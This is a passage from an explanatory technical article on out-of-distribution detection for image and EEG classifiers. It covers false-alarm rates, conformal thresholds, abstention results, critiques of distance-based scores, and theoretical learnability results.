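The detector accepted most of the images in SSB-hard, which contains ImageNet-21k classes that are not in ImageNet-1K. Three of the five sets are far-OOD, so far-OOD results have more weight in the average.

None of these tests covers deliberate attacks, and tiny changes made to an input on purpose can easily defeat existing detectors.

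### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most flags are false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the FPR95 is 27%, about the average for SwinV2-B, the detector flags 73 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only about 13% of flags are correct.

A better score would not help much at this threshold. A perfect score would flag all 100 unfamiliar inputs, but the threshold would still, by definition, flag 5% of the familiar ones, so only 17% of the flagged inputs would be unfamiliar. A stricter standard for flagging would reduce false alarms but usually miss more unfamiliar inputs.

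Whether 13% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a person has to examine each flagged input, most of that work is wasted. If the system instead abstains, or withholds its answer, it leaves about 5% of the familiar inputs unanswered, but the share of unfamiliar inputs among those it answers falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

The operator can control the false-alarm rate with a conformal threshold:

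1. Score n familiar examples that played no part in training the network or fitting the detector.
2. Choose the share α of familiar inputs that the system may reject.
3. Sort the scores from most to least familiar, and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Reject a new input if its score is less familiar than the threshold.

With 999 examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score. If a new input comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks. The detector rejects only the top 50 ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

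This guarantee covers only familiar inputs. A detector that assigned random scores would also meet it, but would catch just 5% of unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee also fails if the familiar data change after the operator sets the threshold.

Even for familiar inputs, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all classes, and the rate may be far higher for some classes than for others. At a 95% threshold, the plain Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2-B rejected test images from only 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With 45 to 50 test images per class, random rejections would have affected about 900 classes. Normalizing the features spread the false alarms more evenly, over 728 classes.

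### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A classifier usually abstains to avoid wrong answers, but an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to one. The movie-review classifier described earlier was as accurate on unfamiliar business reviews as on its own test sentences. Familiar inputs can also lead to errors. A classifier may well misread a scrawl that looks partly like a 4 and partly like a 9, even if it has seen many such scrawls.

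In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained a classifier to tell normal from abnormal EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They created unfamiliar inputs by altering test recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital, such as using the wrong sampling rate or mixing up the electrodes.

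The classifier's top softmax probability detected most of these changes about as well as guessing. Signal in the Noise, a detector based on a generative model, did much better. It runs a continuous flow backward to turn a recording into noise and checks whether the noise looks Gaussian. For recordings sampled at twice the expected rate, its AUROC was 98.9%, compared with 38.3% for the top softmax probability. Plain likelihood again ranked many altered recordings as more familiar than the originals, with an AUROC of 14.3% on the same test.

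Bomatter and Gouk then let the system abstain. They set the threshold for Signal in the Noise with a target of rejecting 1% of familiar recordings, and a second rule rejected any recording for which the classifier's estimated chance of being right was below 60%. In the table, "answered" is the share of recordings the system did not reject. The mixed set combines the original test data with copies sampled at the wrong rate.

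| Rule for abstaining | Familiar, answered | Familiar, accuracy | Mixed, answered | Mixed, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar (Signal in the Noise) | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Uncertain (top softmax) | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

If half of the mixed set consists of altered copies, the classifier was right on about 54.5% of them, not much better than guessing. Signal in the Noise removed nearly all of these copies but hardly improved accuracy on familiar recordings. The softmax rule did the opposite. Combining the two worked best, although the uncertainty rule had to reject more than a tenth of the familiar recordings to raise accuracy on them by about three points.

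Distance can sometimes predict errors even when every input belongs to a known class. Kazanskii and Kasianov tested this on ImageNet classifiers in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025). Their method, embedding-density filtering, is a version of the KNN detector that uses a separate image encoder instead of the classifier's own features. It keeps the classifier's answer only if at least N training images lie within a distance L of the new image. They chose N and L using part of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

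They plotted accuracy against the share of images answered, from 10% to 100%, and measured the filter's improvement over never abstaining as a share of the largest possible improvement. On the rest of ImageNet-V2, a DeiT-Base classifier was 69.6% accurate without abstention. The filter with DINOv2 features achieved 44.9% of the possible improvement, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 83% over the plotted range.

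The benefit depended heavily on the encoder. With features from MobileNet-V2, a small network, the figure for the same classifier was 19.4%. Combining several encoders gave 36.1%, worse than DINOv2 alone. Part of the benefit may therefore come from checking the classifier against a stronger model. Kazanskii and Kasianov also say their comparison with scores based on the classifier's logits is not a direct benchmark, so it is unclear how much the distance adds to the classifier's own confidence.

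### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object that distance is only a proxy for what an operator wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different source. They make the same objection to softmax probabilities, which measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. They argue that better scores can't fix this flaw.

The clearest evidence against softmax scores comes from ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. These photographs are familiar, but the classifier spreads its probability over several labels because more than one is right. Scores based on the classifier's output separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

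Li and colleagues identify two problems with using distances. The first is that the network may not represent the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as with the cats and dogs described earlier. To estimate how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images to tell the two apart. They call the classifier's remaining errors irreducible. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, this irreducible error was more than 5% when separating ImageNet from new classes.

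"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can only rank inputs along one direction. If OOD features formed a ring around the ID features, a linear classifier could do little better than guessing, while the distance to the ID mean would separate the two groups perfectly.

There is better evidence for the second problem, which is that irrelevant directions can mask the difference even when the features contain it. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose how many principal components to keep, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average over four networks. But the components that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an operator can't choose them without knowing what kind of OOD inputs to expect.

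They also examined the usual remedies:

- **Combining distance and confidence** helped on some datasets but not consistently, and it can't help when the features overlap.
- **Training on examples of outliers** improved the detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on known classes in changed form by more than ten points.
- **Adding an "other" class** worked only for similar inputs. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognized bottles as "other" but did poorly on hamsters.
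- **Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights** became less useful with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

Bomatter and Gouk regard their EEG results as strong support for this argument, since the classifier's scores mostly failed to detect altered recordings. But the softmax probability was still useful for judging whether the classifier was likely to be wrong about a familiar recording. And although Li and colleagues also doubt generative models, Signal in the Noise used one to detect most of the alterations well. That success may not carry over to detecting new classes, because the task was to detect faulty recordings.

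A second reply is that distance can be a useful stand-in even if it is imperfect. The 1.6% FPR95 on iNaturalist shows that it can work very well when new inputs look different from the training data. The objection is strongest for near-OOD inputs, where detectors do worst.

Li and colleagues instead want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source, but this is difficult too. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how common OOD inputs are and how likely they are to look like the input in question, and neither can be estimated from ID data. Li and colleagues accept that it is often impossible to choose good examples of "anything else" in advance. Any such method must therefore make assumptions about unfamiliar inputs, as distance scores already do.

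### What familiar data alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when such assumptions are necessary. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm that sees only ID examples gets close to the best available rule as the number of examples grows, for every pair of ID and OOD sources under consideration. They proved that in several settings no algorithm can do this.

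One obstacle is that ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD values between 0.5 and 1.5. A value of 0.7 is equally likely under both. The detector should accept it if most inputs are ID and reject it if most are OOD, but the ID examples don't show which is more common.

Separate sources do not guarantee that detection can be learned either. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, that fully connected networks can learn to detect all non-overlapping OOD sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images, so the result offers little practical reassurance. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

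*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result by showing that non-overlap does not guarantee learnability, even with no limit on the kind of rule and with the number of examples allowed to depend on the source. This is because any finite sample is consistent with too many possible sources. If the training values are scattered between 0 and 1, for example, the ID source might cover the whole interval, or only tiny pieces of it with OOD values in the gaps.

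They also found conditions that make detection learnable, such as a known minimum distance τ between ID and OOD inputs. Their algorithm accepts an input only if it could not be OOD under any source that fits the examples. When τ is known, it accepts every input within τ of a training example, which is the KNN detector with k = 1. Limits on how sharply the ID or OOD density can change also make detection learnable, as long as the sources do not overlap.

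The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If the ID data fill a ball of radius 2τ in 512 dimensions, covering it with balls of radius τ centered on examples takes at least 2⁵¹² examples (about 10¹⁵⁴). Real features probably occupy far fewer dimensions, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data have favorable properties like these. For a distance score, the gap must exist in the features, and feature collapse can remove it even when the images are clearly different.
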